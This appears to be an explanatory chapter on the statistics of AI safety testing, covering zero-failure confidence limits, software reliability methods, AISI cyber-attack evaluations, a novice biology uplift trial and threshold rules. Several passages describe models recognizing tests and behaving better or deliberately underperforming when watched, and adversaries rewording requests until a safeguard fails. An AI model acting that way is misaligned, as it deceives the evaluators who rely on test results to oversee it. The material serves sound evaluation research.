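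The trials must also be independent. Sending a deterministic model one request 300 times counts as a single trial. If the tester wrote 30 requests and reworded each one ten ways, and the model responds the same way to all ten versions, there are only 30 independent trials and the limit is 9.5%.

The calculation assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only 80% of harmful answers, the limit rises from 0.99% to 1.24%. An unknown miss rate adds another fixed error that more trials won't reveal.

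### Inputs chosen by an adversary

The 1% limit applies to requests drawn from the same collection in the same way, but people who want to misuse a model rewrite a request until one version works.

Suppose the model would comply with one in 10,000 of the requests in the collection. A test of 300 random requests would include none of these 97% of the time. But an adversary needs to find only one, and if the model is deterministic, that request will work every time for anyone who copies it. The adversary's chance of success depends on how hard it is to find such a request, which the random test doesn't measure.

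Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) distinguishes agents that fail on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks from agents that fail on different tasks each time. It describes the first kind as preferable because developers can target the faults. This advantage depends on developers finding the faults first, because an attacker who finds a consistent fault can exploit it repeatedly.

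An evaluator can still calculate an upper limit on how often adversaries succeed by treating each person's whole attempt as one trial. Suppose 300 people, drawn at random from some population, each spend a day trying to break the model's safeguards, and none succeeds. The 95% upper limit on the share of that population who would succeed in a day is about 1%. This limit doesn't cover people with more skill or time, or people who share what they learn.

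### Failure rates in deterministic software

Engineers had to interpret failure rates for deterministic programs decades before language models existed. Software doesn't wear out as metal parts do. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, attribute its failures to design faults that are triggered by specific, non-obvious combinations of events. A program with such a fault fails every time the exact combination recurs.

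The uncertainty is about when the program will receive an input that makes it fail. Engineers use an operational profile to describe the inputs a program receives in use and how often it receives each kind. The failure rate is the share of inputs, weighted by this profile, on which the program fails. Like a deterministic model's accuracy on a population of questions, it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 even though the result for each input is fixed.

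A program's failure rate depends on the environment in which it runs. Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. Engineers estimate reliability from tests by using statistical testing, in which a random process produces test cases with the same probabilities as in actual use (Littlewood and Strigini, *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, 1997).

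The nuclear industry has applied this method to software that shuts down reactors. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that engineers tested the software protecting the Sizewell B power station in England on 5,000 simulated emergencies, to support a claim that it would fail in no more than one emergency in 1,000. Software with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would get through 5,000 independent trials without failure only 0.7% of the time.

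Testing cannot show that a system meets much stricter requirements. In civil aviation, a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper shows that someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and sees a program run for some time without failing, should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing. Even 50% confidence in a billion failure-free hours would therefore require first observing a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. By the same reasoning, a model that passes 300 trials has about an even chance of failing at least once in the next 300.

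Some faults are also too rare for testing to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Ordinary users would hardly ever encounter such a fault, but an adversary who searched for it might find it.

### The objection that nobody knows the operational profile

In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue that these methods make unwarranted assumptions and produce overly optimistic failure rates. They accept that a run either succeeds or fails, but deny that the probability of success is usually the same from run to run.

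One example is a program that counts its own runs and fails when the counter overflows, after 65,535 successes in a row. Another is a program that can't handle 29 February. An observer who started watching it on 1 March 2016 would have seen about 35,000 hours of perfect operation before it failed in 2020. A third is a program with hidden functions that a malicious programmer has set to run under conditions no tester thinks of.

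Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples break the rules of the method. The analyst must define a trial, including its starting state, and have reason to think that earlier trials don't affect later ones. A program with a running counter fails this condition unless someone resets the counter before each trial. The leap-year program fails on a kind of input that the test never included, and Ladkin doubts that anyone could justify confidence about such input. He compares the tester to a coin maker whose customers want to toss coins outdoors in winter. A maker that tested its coins indoors in summer can promise the same results only under conditions that match in every way that affects a toss.

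Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call it a textbook mistake to test a date-dependent program without properly sampling the dates on which people will use it. They agree that testing can't demonstrate the extreme reliability that aircraft need, but see no reason to abandon it for systems with more modest targets, such as the system at Sizewell B.

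Engineers can calculate how much an error in the operational profile would matter, though this doesn't remove the objection that nobody knows the profile. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example in which 3,000 tests across five kinds of input produced no failures. The testers expected the rarest kind to make up 0.2% of inputs, so only six tests used it.

| Situation | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
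|---|---|
| Use matches the test | 0.10% |
| The rarest kind makes up 10.2% of inputs instead of 0.2% | 4.0% |
| The same, with 300 extra tests of the rarest kind | 0.22% |
| The same, with 300 extra tests of every kind | 0.10% |

The limit rises to 4.0% because six tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% on that kind of input, and 39% of 10.2% is 4.0%. With 300 extra tests of each kind of input, the original limit holds as long as no kind's share rises by more than 10 percentage points.

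An AI developer could do the same with kinds of request, such as medical questions or code. The method also shows why it is hard to allow for adversaries. If an adversary sends only the rarest kind of request, the other 2,994 tests are irrelevant and the limit is 39%. If the adversary sends a kind that nobody tested, the limit is 100%. Even 39% is too low if the adversary can pick out the worst requests within the rarest kind.

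Analysts can also build doubt about the assumptions into the calculation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives cautious limits for systems with no observed failures without assuming that the tests are independent. A cruder method is to assume that the failure rate exceeds the limit whenever an assumption fails. If an evaluator is 90% sure that the assumptions of the 300-trial test hold, and would be 95% sure of the 1% limit if they did, they should be at least 85.5% sure of it overall.

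These replies are most convincing for a reactor, because its emergencies come from pumps and pipes that don't adapt to the software, and engineers can reset the software after each emergency. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh is also reset, but an agent that keeps notes between tasks may not be. It is harder to ensure that the inputs don't adapt, because people change what they ask once they learn what a model will do. A limit for ordinary use seems defensible if the developer samples real requests and repeats the test as those requests change.

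### Ten attempts at one network attack

Some evaluations count successes at a dangerous task instead of failures of a safeguard. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps per attempt.

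A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer version of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten.

The Wilson interval for three successes in ten runs from about 11% to 60%, and the interval for six in ten runs from about 31% to 83%, so the two overlap widely. If the two versions' nine successes and 11 failures were divided at random into two groups of ten, about 37% of the divisions would be at least as uneven as six to three. These attempts alone are therefore weak evidence that the newer version is better. But the newer version also completed AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, and the earlier version had never completed it.

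Both intervals describe further attempts by the same model on the same network, with the same tools and budget. They don't cover other networks, because results from one network can't show how much success varies between networks. Adding the second network barely helps, because with only two values, a 95% interval needs a multiplier of 12.7 instead of 1.96. The newer version averages 45% over the two networks, with a standard error of 15 points, so the interval extends 191 points either side. AISI says it doesn't use the simulated networks to estimate time horizons because there are so few of them.

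AISI's larger collection of narrower hacking tasks also has few long ones. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Repeated attempts don't add tasks, so the sample size is still six. If these six were a random sample of long tasks, the zero-failure calculation would give a 95% lower limit of 61% for the share of such tasks the model can solve.

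A single success shows that a model can complete the attack, so that conclusion doesn't need an interval. An attacker may also be able to try again. Even at 11% per attempt, the lower end of the first interval, ten independent attempts would have a 68% chance of at least one success.

That calculation suits AISI's simulated network, which had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and make later attempts less likely to succeed. AISI says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

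### A randomized trial with 153 novices

A model can also be dangerous because it helps people do things they couldn't do alone, and measuring that requires human participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with language models or the internet alone. The tasks modelled steps in producing a virus.

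In the group with language models, four of 77 people (5.2%) completed the full set of core tasks, compared with five of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. With nine successes in total, the two counts could not have been closer to equal.

The trial's result is still compatible with a large effect in either direction. An interval that combines the Wilson limits for the two groups runs from about 10 percentage points worse with language models to 7 points better. An improvement of 7 points would double the success rate. The trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if language models had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 22%.

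More people succeeded at individual tasks than at the whole set, so the results for individual tasks contain more information. Hong and colleagues pooled them in a Bayesian model and estimated that people with language models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. Unlike the simple comparison of completion rates, this estimate depends on assumptions about how the effect varies between tasks.

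Random assignment supports a conclusion about these 153 people no matter how the researchers recruited them, just as randomly assigning prompts to the items of a hand-picked benchmark supports a conclusion about those items. But people, unlike benchmark items, can drop out, which could distort the comparison.

Applying the result to other people means assuming that language models would help them about as much. That may be false for someone with some laboratory training, who knows what to ask, or for someone prepared to spend a year on the work. Applying it to newer models means assuming that they help novices no more than models from mid-2025 did. A larger trial with the same models would narrow the interval but would not test either assumption.

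### Tests that draw out too little capability

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example with better prompts, better tools or more computing time. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is.

On "The Last Ones", AISI let models process up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Claude Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. Its three successes in ten attempts therefore describe its performance with that limit. On the narrower tasks, AISI used a simple harness and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

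AISI chose the low limit so that it could compare models over time. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The low limit makes sense for measuring a trend, but someone who wants to know the most a model can do should treat the result as an underestimate.

The lower end of the interval is still a valid lower limit on the model's maximum success rate, because an attacker with a better harness or a larger budget can always fall back on the tested set-up and do at least as well. The upper end allows only for luck in the attempts. Better elicitation could raise the success rate above it, so it isn't a valid upper limit.

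The biology trial has the same limitation because its participants used the models as novices do. Someone more skilled at questioning a model might have got more help from it.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that someone is testing it. It might refuse a harmful request that it would otherwise answer, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. Either behavior would make it look safer than it is.

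Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI found that during training, the share of a model's responses in which it reasoned explicitly about being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Later models need their own measurements, because training can change both how often a model recognises tests and how often it mentions them.

Suppose that a model recognized 62 of the 300 failure-free trials, or about 20.6%, as tests. If we assume that it always behaves well when it recognizes a test, those trials reveal nothing about its behaviour in use. The other 238 give a limit of

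$$1 - 0.05^{1/238} \approx 0.0125,$$

or 1.25% instead of 0.99%. In Bishop and Povyakalo's terms, recognized and unrecognized inputs are two kinds of input, and real use contains only the second.

That is a small change, but the calculation makes two optimistic assumptions. First, it treats the remaining 238 trials as a fair sample of real use, but they will contain too few of the most dangerous requests if the model recognizes those most easily. Second, it assumes that the model mentions every test it recognizes. If it silently recognized half of the 238, only 119 trials are left and the limit is 2.5%. If it recognized all of them, the clean result is no evidence about real use, and the limit is 100%.

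A model that mentions a test may still behave exactly as it would have otherwise, in which case there is no reason to discard the trial. An evaluator can check this by adding obvious signs of a test to a randomly chosen half of a set of realistic requests and comparing the failure rates of the two halves. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the signs have changed the model's behaviour. But if neither half contains any failures, the evaluator learns very little from the comparison.

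### Which end of the interval a threshold should use

Developers and regulators often set a threshold of capability or risk above which a model needs extra safeguards. The threshold often lies inside the interval around a model's score, so they need a rule for that case.

In a footnote in their 2022 letter, Littlewood and Strigini object to the two-sided intervals that an international safety standard gives for failure rates. They argue that users of a safety system want to know how confident they can be that its failure rate is below some level, and don't need to show that it is above some level. These users therefore need a one-sided upper limit, as does a developer who wants to show that a model is safe enough to release without extra safeguards.

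Suppose a policy requires safeguards for any model that would complete "The Last Ones" in at least half of its attempts. Three successes in ten attempts give a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 56%, so the developer hasn't shown that the model is below the threshold. Nine successes in 30 would lower the limit to 45%, which is enough to show that the model is below the threshold in the tested set-up.

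A rule that uses the lower end of the interval would require safeguards only once the evidence shows that the model is above the threshold. Three successes in ten attempts give a lower limit of about 13%, so the rule would not require safeguards. This gives developers a reason to test less. With only two attempts, no result could trigger the safeguards, because even two successes give a lower limit of 22%. Under the upper-end rule, two failures in two attempts leave an upper limit of 78%, so a developer who wants to avoid the safeguards has a reason to run more attempts.

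The main objection to using the upper end is that many harmless models would need expensive safeguards only because nobody had tested them enough. These false alarms seem acceptable when another 20 attempts would settle the matter, as they might here, and when the harm from missing a dangerous model would be much greater. They are harder to accept when no practical test could bring the upper limit below the threshold, as when the threshold is a failure rate of one in a million.

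Engineers often handle that problem by requiring less reliability from each component. Sizewell B's software had to meet only a modest reliability target because the station also had a separate hard-wired protection system. Similarly, a developer can add a filter that checks a model's answers. If the model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests and the filter misses 1% of those answers, a harmful answer gets through on only one request in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. But Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper reports that separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If the filter fails on the same requests as the model, the combined failure rate could be as high as 1%, so the developer has to test the two together.

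The threshold should also apply to a particular kind of harm. The Princeton researchers warn that average results can hide rare catastrophic failures among many harmless ones, and recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity. If a model makes six trivial mistakes in 300 trials and no serious ones, its overall failure rate is 2%, but the upper limit on its serious failure rate is still about 1%.

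The upper end of the interval tends to be too low when elicitation is weak or the model recognizes that it is being tested, so a developer who relies on it should improve the test first or leave a margin below the threshold. The size of the margin is a judgement, because the interval doesn't measure the effect of either problem.

The choice of rule can determine whether safeguards are required. If a policy counts a doubling of novices' success at a typical laboratory task as dangerous, the upper-end rule would require safeguards given the biology trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62, but the lower-end rule would not. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore choose the rule before seeing the results.
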